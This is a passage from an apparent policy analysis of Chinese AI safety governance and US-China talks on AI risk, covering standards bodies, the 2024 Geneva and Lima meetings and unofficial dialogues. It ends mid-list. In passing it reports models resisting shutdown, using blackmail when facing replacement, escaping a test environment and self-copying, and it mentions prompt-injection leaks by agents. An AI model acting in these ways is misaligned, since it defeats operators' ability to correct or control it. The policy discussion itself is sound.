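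Zhou's proposal would also help Chinese companies, because a model that passed its tests at home could enter foreign markets with fewer delays. This benefit doesn't make the proposal insincere. Countries already accept each other's test results for many ordinary products, mainly to save exporters money.

TC260's priorities for 2026, published four days after that meeting, included AI agents, guardrails, personal data, human-like companions and the grading of AI applications by risk. None was specifically about biological weapons or loss of control, although the work on agents could cover some loss-of-control risks. In May, WG9 discussed 16 proposed national standards with more than 350 representatives of over 200 organisations, according to Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026). The group therefore has plenty of support, and its chair cares about frontier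 risks, but its programme is mostly about products already in use.

CnAISDA has more contact with foreigners but less influence over Chinese companies. AI Safety in China reports that leading Chinese institutions launched it at the 2025 AI summit in Paris. Its members, which include Tsinghua University, Shanghai AI Lab and CAICT, kept their own staff and budgets, so China could have a counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes without first deciding which ministry should control it.

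This arrangement also leaves CnAISDA without regulatory power, so it can't order a developer to submit a model for testing. If a foreign institute reached an understanding with CnAISDA, a Chinese ministry would still have to put it into effect.

CnAISDA's Chinese name puts development before safety, the reverse of its English name. CAICT's account of international cooperation in 2025 mentions an event on technical progress and applications that CnAISDA hosted at the World AI Conference. Some of the network's leading experts worry a great deal about catastrophic risk, but its existence is weaker evidence of what the government as a whole believes.

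### CAICT's ranking of loss of control

CAICT has been unusually explicit about its priorities. In November 2025 it proposed ranking AI risks by their severity, their likelihood and the maturity of the technology involved. According to AI Safety in China, severe harms that were likely and already visible in current systems came first. Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries were a medium priority, because they were likely but less severe. Loss of control over artificial general intelligence was a medium-to-low priority.

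CAICT rated the severity of losing control of AI as very high, but it lowered the overall risk rating because it thought the event unlikely in the near term and the technology immature. These reasons overlap, since the event is unlikely soon because the technology is immature. The method therefore lowers the rating of a future risk almost twice for the same reason, and it would do this to any danger that regulators ought to prepare for in advance. CAICT did recommend long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

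The report also left out chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The newsletter AI Safety in China described this as surprising, because CAICT's president had publicly stressed the importance of these risks. The omission may reflect who wrote the report, but it makes it harder to claim that Chinese technical agencies had agreed on a list of catastrophic risks by late 2025.

CAICT's position shifted somewhat over the next three months. Its next report, *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), cites experimental evidence of loss of control. In one test, OpenAI's o3 resisted shutdown in seven of 100 runs, and in another, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 often turned to blackmail when it faced replacement. The report also acknowledges that companies using AI cannot easily calculate the probability of events such as its use in biological or chemical weapons. This weakens the ranking, which requires an estimate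 of likelihood.

In February 2026 CAICT, China's main state-backed AI tester, added frontier risks to its AI Safety Benchmark, the set of tests it runs on Chinese models. The new categories include deception, self-awareness, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. CAICT's published results for 2025 had covered only factual errors and the safety of coding models, and the tests it announced for the first half of 2026 covered only part of the expanded list. It had therefore formally recognized frontier risks before it routinely tested for them.

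### What the binding rules cover

CAICT describes China's system as a chain of algorithm filings, safety assessments and special enforcement campaigns. In 2025 the Cyberspace Administration ran one campaign against the misuse of AI and another against problems with online platforms' algorithms. The assessment standard puts political content first, so a company can fail the assessment if its chatbot gives the wrong answer about politics. No comparable rule requires a company to show that its model won't resist shutdown.

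| Measure | Legal force | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| Filing and security assessment | Binding | Illegal and politically sensitive content |
| Rules on AI companions | Binding | Services that imitate people, including AI partners for minors |
| AI clause in the Cybersecurity Law | Law, but adds no duties for developers | General support for AI development and safety |
| Policy on AI agents, May 2026 | Government policy | Finding, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour |
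| National standard for agent safety | Mandatory once issued; drafting had begun by September 2026 | Safety of AI agents |
| AI Safety Governance Framework | Recommendation | All risks, including weapons and loss of control |

Chinese government bodies have focused on current harms for several years. In August 2024, Zhuang Rongwen, the head of the Cyberspace Administration, gave leaked personal information, fake information and intellectual property violations as his examples of AI misuse, AI Safety in China reported. China's first national standards on AI security, completed in 2025, also covered current harms but not frontier risks, according to AI Safety in China. TC260 had already written about self-replicating AI by then, but the standards did not include that passage.

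Censorship is probably the main reason Chinese regulators put political content first. The Cyberspace Administration polices the Chinese internet, and the Communist Party regards control of information as essential to its rule. Political content is also easier to test for. An official can put a list of questions to a chatbot and count the bad answers, while there is no agreed test for whether a model will escape its operators. Regulators everywhere prefer to enforce what they can measure, although few others put political content first.

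Chinese agencies can evidently react within weeks to a new technical danger when they can see it. In early 2026 OpenClaw, a program that lets AI agents carry out tasks on a user's computer, spread rapidly in China. The industry ministry warned of security flaws in February, and the national emergency team warned in March that hidden instructions on web pages could make an agent leak data. The Ministry of State Security published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual" for users, though even here it raised a concern about content, that OpenClaw might spread misinformation.

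The rules on agents could matter more than anything else in the table. In May 2026 the cyberspace regulator, the economic planner and the industry ministry named "operational loss of control" as a security risk. They told developers to improve how they detect and stop improper behaviour by agents, and said users should keep the final say. The Standard's version of the Reuters article adds that China has begun drafting a mandatory standard for agent safety, which Concordia's Brian Tse says would be the first in the world.

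"Loss of control" in these documents can mean a fairly ordinary failure, such as an agent deleting the wrong files. TC260 published a 90-page report on agents in 2026 that, according to AI Safety in China, concentrated on data leaks, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread between systems. But TC260 also proposed limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene. Those measures would also help against a more dangerous system, provided it could not disable them.

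China has no comprehensive AI law. Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, wants one that would let the State Council, China's cabinet, suspend the development or deployment of extremely dangerous AI. Two groups of scholars now include extreme risks in their proposals for such a law. Sun Xiaobo, the Foreign Ministry official responsible for AI, told a United Nations meeting in August 2026 that China was accelerating research into broader legislation. Research is a modest commitment, and the government had first announced plans for a law in 2023.

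### The warnings of 2026

Senior officials' statements became more specific in 2026. On September 1, Wang Lihong, a senior official at the Cyberspace Administration, called for particular vigilance about frontier models that escape test environments, get around safety limits and attack real systems. AI Safety in China reported on September 10 that the regulator had flagged loss of control and risks where AI and biology meet. Two years earlier, the regulator's head had talked about fake information and copyright.

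The warning about biology matters because earlier official texts treated such risks unevenly. In November 2025 the central government's arms control white paper called the risks from AI and dual-use chemicals "increasingly prominent", but its sections on biological, nuclear and cyber threats did not mention AI. China had recently helped host an international workshop on AI and chemical safety, so the government may have singled out chemicals partly to advertise that work.

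*AI Safety in China* reported that AI safety was gaining attention in national security planning in early 2025. On September 13, 2026, State Security Minister Chen Yixin wrote that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously threaten China's critical infrastructure. Chen was worried about American power as well as AI, and he proposed strengthening China's own security. His warning suggests that Beijing has good reason to want information from Washington, but it is weaker evidence that Beijing would restrict Chinese models.

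Chinese models can misbehave in the same way. Researchers said that Moonshot's Kimi K3 got past a UK AISI test environment in August. Wang's warning described the behaviour in general terms, so it would apply to K3 as much as to an American model. This makes it better evidence than Chen's article of concern about the technology itself.

### What China offers other countries

China's main international offers are the Global AI Governance Action Plan and the World AI Cooperation Organization. The plan, published in July 2025, calls for common approaches to risk assessment and standards, and for help to developing countries with infrastructure and training. Premier Li Qiang proposed the organisation at the same time, and it was founded in July 2026 with 29 members.

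Xi Jinping spoke at the launch in Shanghai, during the first World AI Conference he had attended. He said that AI should "always remain under human control" and that governments should pay close attention to risks from the technology itself and from its use. His speech doesn't commit any agency to a particular test or limit, but Chinese officials watch the leader's wording closely when they write policy, and TC260 used nearly the same wording two months later.

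TC260 also named the new organisation as an "authoritative" platform for international cooperation. The organisation has 29 members, far fewer than the United Nations, which China says should have the main role in governing AI. The United States rejects that role for the UN. When the UN appointed a scientific panel on AI in February 2026, the US government called it "a significant overreach".

China's emphasis on training and access appeals to countries that have little AI of their own, and it gives China influence over the rules they adopt. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China sees Beijing's tighter regulation and willingness to slow model releases as part of a decade-long contest over whose technology the developing world will use and who will set global rules. In her view, caution helps China's reputation as a supplier.

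Chinese experts have proposed more demanding measures. In November 2025 a committee of the World Internet Conference, which the Cyberspace Administration organises, proposed cross-border early warning and emergency procedures under the UN, including halting risky experiments and deployments. About 40 Chinese and foreign experts contributed to the proposal. The regulator's willingness to host it does not mean that the regulator has adopted it, and the official summaries of the conference's main sessions barely mentioned AI and left out AI safety.

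### Beijing's response to calls for a slowdown

In September 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI called for slower frontier AI development. Chinese state media treated this as a plan to protect America's lead. According to an article carried by CNA, *China Daily* called it a "coordinated play" and the *Global Times* accused Anthropic of using a "Cold War playbook". On September 14 Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" served nobody.

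TC260 published its third framework, which warns about AI that improves itself beyond human control, on the same day. On September 15 Guo sounded more conciliatory. He called on countries to strengthen safeguards promptly so that AI does not get "out of control", and said that no single country or company could solve the problem alone (ETV Bharat, *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks*, 2026).

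These positions are more consistent than they first appear. The Chinese government accepts that AI could escape control and wants governments to manage the danger through standards, testing and state supervision. It did not endorse slowing down and, unlike Anthropic, has not proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies. TC260's framework includes commitments on safety but makes promoting innovation the "first priority".

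The hostility is puzzling, because a slowdown by American companies alone would help China catch up. Chinese commentators apparently expected a different outcome. The *Global Times* predicted technological barriers and an American monopoly over regulation, while *China Daily* complained of a club that had written its membership rules before inviting anyone. *China Daily* also argued that a safety framework without China "is not quite global". This argument is at least compatible with wanting to join the negotiations, but neither newspaper proposed that China slow its own development if it were included.

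### Two explanations for the same record

One reading is that Chinese concern about dangerous AI is real and growing. Successive official texts support this. TC260 first treated loss of control as hypothetical and later described actual cases, the Cyberspace Administration began to warn about models escaping their test environments, and CAICT added deception to its tests. Some of this work takes Chinese officials effort and attracts little foreign attention. TC260's admission about open models is also hard to explain as diplomacy.

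On the other reading, Beijing uses safety to justify things it wants anyway: political control at home, standing abroad and access to technology. The content rules are the best evidence for the political control. TC260 wrote even its first framework partly for foreigners. SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) says the framework was meant to carry out China's Global AI Governance Initiative and build consensus among governments, companies and international bodies. The third version lists foreign export controls as a supply chain risk, in the same classification as models that deceive their testers. Under that classification, lifting chip restrictions would be a safety measure.

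Much of the record is consistent with both sincere concern about AI risks and political self-interest, and the two can coexist. A party that fears losing political control has good reason to fear a powerful AI system that ignores its orders, so concern for regime security can make it sincerely worried about losing control of AI. China can also enjoy the prestige of leading a safety organisation while believing what it says there. Whatever China's motives, foreign negotiators need to know whether it would still act on safety when that conflicted with growth, prestige or access to chips.

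The clearest sign that Beijing takes AI risks seriously would be if it stopped a leading Chinese developer from releasing a model that had passed the political tests but failed one for biological misuse or loss of control. The evidence would be stronger if the company lost customers because of the delay and no foreign government had offered anything in return. China had not publicly done this by the autumn of 2026. Z.ai itself announced the delay to GLM-5.3, and the export controls proposed in October would restrict sales abroad, which governments do for many reasons besides safety.

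Such a decision might never become public, since a regulator can tell a company privately to wait. The mandatory standard for agents will be easier to judge. If it requires developers to prove that an agent obeys a shutdown order even when disobeying would help it finish its task, and bars agents that fail, the warnings of 2026 will have led to a real constraint on Chinese companies. If it covers only data leaks and forbidden content, that would support the more sceptical reading.

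## The 2024 Geneva talks and the statement on nuclear weapons

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI risk in Geneva on May 14, 2024, but reached no agreement. Six months later, their presidents agreed on one sentence about AI and nuclear weapons. American export controls on chips were in force throughout, so the two episodes are a fair test of what the countries can do together while one restricts the other's access to technology.

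### The meeting in Geneva

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed at a November 2023 summit in Woodside, near San Francisco, that government experts should discuss the risks of advanced AI. Before the experts met, an American official ruled out negotiating over US policies to protect technology, South China Morning Post (2024) reported. Global Times' *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024) reported that American officials had also told the press they expected no concrete agreements.

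Tarun Chhabra, who ran technology policy at the National Security Council (NSC), and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology, led the American delegation. It included officials from the Commerce Department, which runs the export controls. Yang Tao, head of the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese delegation, which included officials from the science and industry ministries, the economic planning commission, the Cyberspace Administration and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office.

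The two governments published separate accounts. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) describes a "candid and constructive" discussion in which the Americans raised concerns about the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC". CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024) gives China's version, which describes an "in-depth, professional and constructive" exchange. The Chinese side called for the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI and protested against American "restrictions and repression". Neither account mentioned the other side's complaint. Geopolitechs, which translated the Chinese account, saw "very limited consensus" in it and no material outcome.

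### Disputed accounts of what went wrong

Later accounts are much blunter. Two come from former officials who were close to the talks. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, wrote *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026). Chris McGuire, who led US-China AI policy at the NSC, wrote *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*. McGuire was also deputy head of the NSC's technology directorate from 2022 to 2024, according to CSIS's *China's EUV Manhattan Project and Export Control Mythbusting with Chris McGuire*.

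The others come from researchers outside the Biden administration, including Singer, in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026); MacCarthy and Schonander; and the former official Ryan Hass, who discussed the talks in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026).

| Account | Connection to the meeting | What happened, on this account |
|---|---|---|
| McGuire | NSC official; does not say he attended | American technical experts outlined shared risks, while Chinese diplomats complained about chip controls |
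| Sullivan | National security adviser; does not say he attended | No significant results, but both sides identified risks that needed more work |
| Singer | Second-hand | The two sides expected to have different conversations |
| MacCarthy and Schonander | Second-hand | A technical team met a political one, and the talks veered into politics and trade |
| Hass, for Brookings | Second-hand | The meeting was "shambolic" because diplomats had not agreed an agenda beforehand |

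Only the two government statements are first-hand, and both are short and diplomatic. The five later accounts are all American, and the outside researchers may have heard the story from the same few US officials, so their agreement with McGuire is weaker evidence than it seems. MacCarthy and Schonander write that the meeting focused on military uses of AI, but both governments described a broader discussion of AI risks.

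McGuire was well placed to know what happened, but his article argues for tighter export controls, and his account of China coming to safety talks only to ask for chips supports that argument. His description of the Chinese delegation as "diplomats" is also incomplete. Both governments' lists include the ministries and regulators that deal with AI in China, and Project Syndicate's *Managing the Sino-American AI Race* acknowledges that the meeting included them. But the lists name agencies, so they don't show who did most of the talking. If Yang did, McGuire's description could still be fair.

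The Americans also brought politics to the talks. They accused China of misusing AI and had refused in advance to discuss the subject China cared about most. Sullivan recalls that both sides identified areas of risk, which is hard to reconcile with a meeting in which only one side talked about risk, although he has his own reasons to present the talks as useful.

The Brookings proposal is for each side to send officials and technical experts who match the other's. That would probably help with a discussion of testing methods, but China seems to have chosen its delegation based on what it wanted to discuss. According to *Managing the Sino-American AI Race*, Beijing saw the talks as being about relations with Washington first and AI governance second. Many Chinese experts thought the risks on the American list were distant, while export controls were already hurting Chinese companies. Some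 suspected that the safety agenda was a way to keep China in second place. A government with those views would have given engineers the same instructions as the diplomats.

Singer reports that in 2024 the United States rejected a "chips for safety" exchange, in which it would have loosened export controls in return for Chinese safety commitments. China resisted American efforts to discuss AI risks separately from the controls. This disagreement was substantive, and with a better agenda the two sides would only have discovered it sooner.

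### Why there was no second round for two years

Helen Toner, an AI policy analyst at Georgetown University, said at the time that the real test of the talks would be whether they continued, according to *U.S. and China Seek AI Agreement*. By that standard they failed, since the two governments did not agree to resume them until May 2026.

Neither government's account of the Geneva talks included a date for another meeting or a working group to prepare one. Biden remained in office for eight months after Geneva without holding a second round. The dispute over chips is a more likely cause of that delay than the coming change of president. China had little reason to return if the United States still refused to discuss its export controls, and American officials would have gained little from hosting another protest about them. The change of president in January 2025 probably explains part of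 the gap after that, since the new administration had to decide whether it wanted the talks.

Contact on AI continued in other ways. The two countries co-sponsored each other's UN resolutions on AI in 2024, and Sullivan told CNN (2026) that he had a series of high-level meetings with his Chinese counterpart. The nuclear statement appears to have come out of this political channel. That counts against the view that the main problem at Geneva was a lack of engineers, although a statement of principle requires less technical knowledge than a shared test.

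### One sentence on nuclear weapons

Biden and Xi met in Lima, Peru, on November 16, 2024. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" and committed to developing military AI prudently and responsibly.

The Chinese wording on nuclear weapons is almost identical. The main text from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), includes the nuclear sentence but omits the one on military AI. A few hours later, the ministry's spokesperson published *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), which includes both. The main text may have omitted the military AI sentence only because it was a summary, but the omission suggests that both governments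 most wanted people to notice the nuclear sentence.

In June 2023 Sullivan had said he wanted a global accord under which AI could never authorise the use of nuclear weapons without a human in the decision (Deccan Herald, *US will try to bring China into arms control talks*). He did not get it at Woodside. In September 2024 China also declined to sign a declaration on military AI at a summit in Seoul, although it was not legally binding (AFP, in Fortune, *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons*, 2024).

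China accepted the Lima sentence two months later. Reporters asked Sullivan what had changed, and he told them to ask the Chinese. The wording may partly explain the change. The Seoul declaration called for human control and involvement in the actions that lead up to and carry out a nuclear decision, while the Lima sentence covers only the decision. The Lima sentence was also an agreement between two leaders, so China did not have to join a text that dozens of other countries had drafted.

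### What it binds and why nobody can check it

The Lima sentence has no legal force. It appears in separate summaries of a meeting and does not define "human control", require reporting or set a penalty for breaking it. MacCarthy and Schonander call it a mutual declaration that fell short of a formal agreement.

The statement also allows AI to play a large role in launch decisions. Suppose an AI system analyses satellite and radar data, reports incoming missiles and recommends a launch, and the president has six minutes to respond. If he approves, a human has made the decision, even though he may have had no way to tell whether the system was right.

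Neither country can verify that the other is keeping its word. An inspector would need to see how a launch order passes through the other side's command system, and both governments guard that information closely because an enemy could use it to disable their weapons. Even a full inspection would soon be out of date, since engineers can change software without any outward sign. Sullivan writes that algorithms are much harder to count than missiles and warheads, which have detectable signatures.

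The two governments could accept an unverifiable promise because neither needed to trust the other. A leader who wants to keep the power to use nuclear weapons has no reason to give it to a machine, even if a rival does. *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (RSIS, 2024) notes that the United States made its own commitment in 2022 and had been asking China to match it. *China says no to AI-powered nukes* (Nover) adds that an American memorandum of October 2024 barred AI from bypassing the procedures for a nuclear launch. MacCarthy and Schonander conclude that the two sides negotiated only when and where to announce the policy.

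This is mostly right, but it overlooks one situation in which the promise could matter. A country that feared losing its leaders in a surprise attack might want a system that retaliated automatically. China has far fewer nuclear weapons than the United States and more reason to worry about such an attack. The promise would then rule out something a Chinese planner might want, and the lack of verification would start to matter.

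### How much the statement proves

Sullivan values the statement mainly as a precedent. Right after the Lima meeting, he told reporters that he saw no imminent risk of anyone giving AI control of nuclear weapons (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting*, 2024). He warned instead that two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to agree on anything in either field.

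What happened in Lima supports him. Xi criticised the export controls at the same meeting, and Biden defended them. The American summary includes the nuclear sentence and a promise to keep restricting advanced technology, and no public account mentions any concession on chips in return. So the controls did not prevent a narrow agreement, even though they had dominated China's complaints in Geneva. To put pressure on Washington, China could have refused to affirm the sentence, but it chose not to.

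CEPA's *China, the US, and Averting Nuclear Götterdämmerung* infers from Sullivan's briefing that the two countries had held much deeper nuclear talks than outsiders had guessed. The briefing is weak evidence for that, because Sullivan described the statement as a place to start and said he was not predicting further steps.

Sceptics can also point to the statement's timing. Biden had two months left in office, and The Diplomat's *Biden, Xi Reflect on Evolutions in China-US Relations in Their Final Meeting* (2024) observed that initiatives launched under a lame-duck president have little value. Sullivan admitted that he had no assurance Donald Trump would keep to the statement. However, the two governments returned to the subject of military decisions in 2026, after the change of president.

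McGuire's objection is more serious. He calls the statement sensible and important, but he thinks nuclear launch is probably the only military use of AI that both countries would willingly give up. Limits on China's AI development would require China to give something up, so the statement is almost no evidence that Beijing would accept the limits McGuire wants. MacCarthy and Schonander agree that neither side gave anything up, yet they think the statement could be a model for later understandings. It is decent evidence that the two countries could manage the exchange of good practice that MacCarthy and Schonander propose.

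Agreeing to the statement did have some drawback for China, though. Sullivan writes that Russia had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies, so China was visibly putting some distance between itself and Moscow. He adds that Chinese officials are inherently sceptical of American proposals to reduce risk. These are an American negotiator's views of Chinese motives, but they would help explain why it took so long to agree on such an easy sentence.

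Sullivan wrote in his article that the negotiation took "more than a year", but told CNN it took "nearly a year". He also told CNN that the statement was "relatively low-hanging fruit", although he had written a month earlier that there was no low-hanging fruit with the Chinese government. The length of the negotiation is the most discouraging part, because both sides already agreed on the substance. McGuire estimates that AI models were doubling in capability every four months in 2026. At that rate, they would double three times during another negotiation of the same length.

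## Unofficial talks, and the subjects experts think the two sides could work on

American and Chinese experts kept discussing AI during the two years when their governments held no formal talks about it. They met in unofficial talks, also called Track II, where scholars, former officials and company staff exchange views without binding their governments. Concordia AI counts 12 such dialogues between China and the West, according to Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat who now works on AI safety. Two of them, one about military AI and one about catastrophic risks, have published enough for outsiders to judge what they produced.

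### The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue

The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) began a dialogue on AI and national security in October 2019. They had held 11 rounds by January 2025, when participants described the work in the Brookings webinar *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025). CISS has since put the total at 14.

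The organisers published nothing for the first few years, which took some pressure off the participants. Before the early rounds, each delegation wrote memos on subjects such as how AI systems can fail. Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue, thinks the memos on failures were among the most useful. A memo showing that Chinese engineers understand the dangers gives Americans less reason to expect them to skip precautions, and so less reason to skip precautions themselves in order to keep up.

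Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford, designed war games for the group. In some scenarios, an AI system caused an accident that could escalate a conflict, and she wrote them so that players couldn't tell whose system it was. Americans and Chinese sometimes played on the same team. The delegations also took turns proposing scenarios, and Schneider says the differences between their proposals showed which dangers worried each side most.

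In August 2024 the two institutions published a glossary of AI terms. Dong Ting of CISS said that when the group discussed phrases such as "meaningful human control", it also tried to work out why the two sides understood them differently. This is useful preparation for negotiators, given how much confusion the word *anquan* causes. But because scholars wrote the glossary, officials are free to ignore it.

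Some gaps remained after five years. Schneider said the United States had published policies on the military use of AI and that the Americans were still waiting for China to publish equivalents. The Chinese participants were also more doubtful than the Americans that artificial general intelligence, which would match or surpass human thinking, was close. Xiao Qian, deputy director of CISS, said new sanctions sometimes made the meetings harder to hold.

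### The scientists' red lines

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together leading AI scientists and governance experts. Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua, both Turing Award winners, started them in October 2023 with Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua. At their second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, the scientists signed IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which lists five things that AI systems should never do or be able to do:

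- **Replication or improvement:** copy or improve themselves unless humans explicitly approve and help
- **Power seeking:** act to increase their own power and influence unduly
- **Weapons:** substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction
- **Cyberattacks:** carry out attacks on their own that cause serious financial losses or similar harm
- **Deception:** consistently mislead their designers or regulators about whether they might cross one of the other lines

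The scientists wanted governments to register models and training runs above a certain size or ability, and developers to show that their models would stay within the limits. They also proposed an international audit of each country's regulations. Countries that failed would lose access to global markets, so trade would be a means of enforcement. In Venice that September, the scientists added a call for agreements on emergency preparedness, according to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024).

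Most of the lines concern what a system can do, and on a strict reading some models may have crossed them. More than half of the models in Shanghai AI Lab's 2025 experiment showed a tendency to copy themselves, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 once completed a simulated attack on a company network. One could argue that K3's attack didn't cross a line because it caused no financial loss. The statement doesn't resolve this, because the scientists left the methods for testing the lines to later work.

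The fifth meeting, in London in April 2026, focused on a more immediate danger. According to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026), the signatories warned that people with minimal technical skill would have some state-level cyberattack abilities within a year, and they thought biological misuse would soon follow. They treated loss of control as one of the broader challenges ahead and asked governments to commit to coordinated prevention.

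### How much reached the governments

Participants in the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue link it to the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. Colin Kahl, who led the American delegation, said the group had agreed that humans should stay in control of nuclear launch decisions, and that he was proud Biden and Xi had endorsed the principle. Andrew Forrest, whose foundation supports the dialogue, went further, crediting the glossary for the progress. Neither man cited an official who had used the group's work.

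The glossary came out in August 2024, when, by Jake Sullivan's account, officials had already been negotiating for most of a year, so it can't have started the nuclear negotiation. Earlier rounds of the unofficial talks may have made the idea more familiar in Beijing, but the only public evidence is that participants believe they did and that the wording is similar.

Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* claims that the dialogue helped lay the groundwork for the Geneva talks in May 2024. Any groundwork it laid was poor, since the two delegations arrived in Geneva expecting different conversations. Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, a paper by members of both delegations, is a better candidate for having influenced official talks. It appeared in 2026 before the May summit, after which Treasury Secretary Bessent said the new official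 talks would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. But many other people, including the IDAIS scientists, were urging the same thing that spring, so the paper's influence is uncertain.

The evidence for IDAIS is just as thin. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* reports that the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm". This account appears on the website of FAR.AI, which handled the dialogues' press enquiries in 2023. Later Chinese texts resemble the statement. TC260 wrote about self-replicating AI six months afterwards, and Shanghai AI Lab's 2025 framework also has "red lines". Yao is also a leading figure in CnAISDA, so the ideas could plausibly have spread through him. But he might have given the same advice in China without meeting any foreign scientists.

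R. David Edelman, an American participant in the Brookings dialogue, makes a more modest case for unofficial talks in a Brookings podcast. He says officials rarely have time for a hundred hours of discussion or a fifty-page study, so outsiders can do that work, and governments can adopt the results or deny any connection with them. This is a sensible reason to hold such talks. But because governments can deny the connection, successful talks may leave no trace, which makes claims of influence nearly impossible to disprove.

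### Joint research that helps a rival

American and Chinese researchers collaborate on AI more than researchers from any other two countries do. A government deciding which of this work to encourage needs to know when it would help the other side too much. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, propose four questions to ask about any joint project on AI safety:

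1. Would it advance the abilities of the most capable AI systems in general?
2. Would it improve the rival's abilities relative to one's own?
3. Would it expose secrets about other sensitive technology or infrastructure?
4. Would it give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software?

A common standard for reporting AI incidents would be a fairly safe subject for the two sides to work on. Experts from both countries would agree on what counts as an incident, how to grade its severity and what information to share. The standard would mostly record what both sides already know, so neither would gain new abilities, and it could leave out details that touch on national security. Neither side would need access to the other's models. The main danger is that one country could bend the standard to suit its own companies, which Bucknall and colleagues say has happened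 in other fields. The incident channel of September 2026 would need such a standard.

A joint test of how well models can carry out cyberattacks fails on three of the four questions. Testers use special techniques to draw out a model's best performance, and the other side could use them to improve its own models. For example, telling a model to "think step by step" raised scores on many tasks, and developers later built that instruction into some products. A realistic test might also show how a country's power grid or banks defend themselves. If the testers shared a computer system, either side could tamper with it. The first question is of little concern because measuring an ability doesn't usually increase it.

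Bucknall and colleagues conclude that shared protocols and research on ways to check each other's claims are easier subjects for cooperation than shared infrastructure and evaluations. They don't advise governments to avoid the harder subjects, some parts of which are fairly safe. For example, countries can share the software that runs a test without sharing the test questions, as Shanghai AI Lab showed when it used Britain's Inspect.

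The four questions measure only the risks of cooperation, and the paper does not weigh them against the benefits. This matters because testing for cyber and weapons abilities is risky to share for much the same reason that it is valuable, while an incident standard is safe partly because it requires little of anyone.

### What the two countries' documents have in common

In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025), Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues looked for common ground in what each country had written for its own audience. They collected 44 documents in April 2024, 30 Chinese and 14 American, including regulations, standards, draft laws and company papers. They left out international declarations because governments have more reason in those to tell other countries what they want to hear.

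The researchers read the documents in the original languages and labelled 430 passages by the risk or governance method each discussed. Two of them then separately judged how far the countries agreed on each subject, and resolved any differences through discussion. They rated overlap "strong" if most or all of the material agreed, "moderate" if there was agreement but also important differences, and "weak" if most of the material differed.

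| Overlap | Risks | Methods of governance |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little information for users; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; bringing companies, experts and officials together |
| Moderate | Dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity; bias; lack of robustness; systems that nobody can explain | Model evaluations; adversarial testing; outside audits; licensing; watermarking |
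| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; liability; limits on inputs; pilot schemes |

Agreement is strongest on fairly ordinary problems and weaker on dangerous capabilities. Both countries test for chemical risks, for example, but their tests measure different things. CAICT's safety benchmark tested models on hazardous chemicals, but listed the subject under "content security" with gambling and pornography. American officials asked how much more a model would help someone build a weapon than an internet search would.

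The survey is now out of date on both sides. Most of the American passages came from the executive branch, especially President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which has since been rescinded. The Chinese documents predate all three versions of TC260's framework, so the survey probably understates official Chinese concern about weapons and loss of control. Siddiqui and colleagues also warn that common ground doesn't show where talks would do the most good.

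They recommend dividing subjects by who should discuss them. Governments would discuss tests for national security risks and the spread of advanced AI to non-state actors, while standards bodies would work on the reliability of commercial products. Unofficial groups would explore newer ideas, such as using AI to evaluate other AI systems.

### Kimmel's poll

In September 2026 Kimmel published a poll of 13 people in the newsletter ChinaTalk that asked which subjects official talks could advance. He drew some of the subjects from the work of Siddiqui and colleagues. Seven of the respondents were former US officials who had taken part in official dialogues with China under Presidents Obama, Trump and Biden. The other six work on AI safety or take part in unofficial talks about it.

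Each person rated twelve subjects from 1 to 5 on both feasibility and value. Feasibility meant the chance that a government dialogue would make meaningful progress, given the ways US-China talks can go wrong. Value meant the subject's importance for reducing serious risks from advanced AI.

Both groups thought cooperation would be valuable, but the former officials put only two subjects above 50% for feasibility:

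- nuclear risk, on which the two governments had already agreed once
- using new AI models to find and close security holes in open-source software

The second group was more optimistic about nearly every subject and also considered the subjects more urgent. Four subjects led when Kimmel combined feasibility and value:

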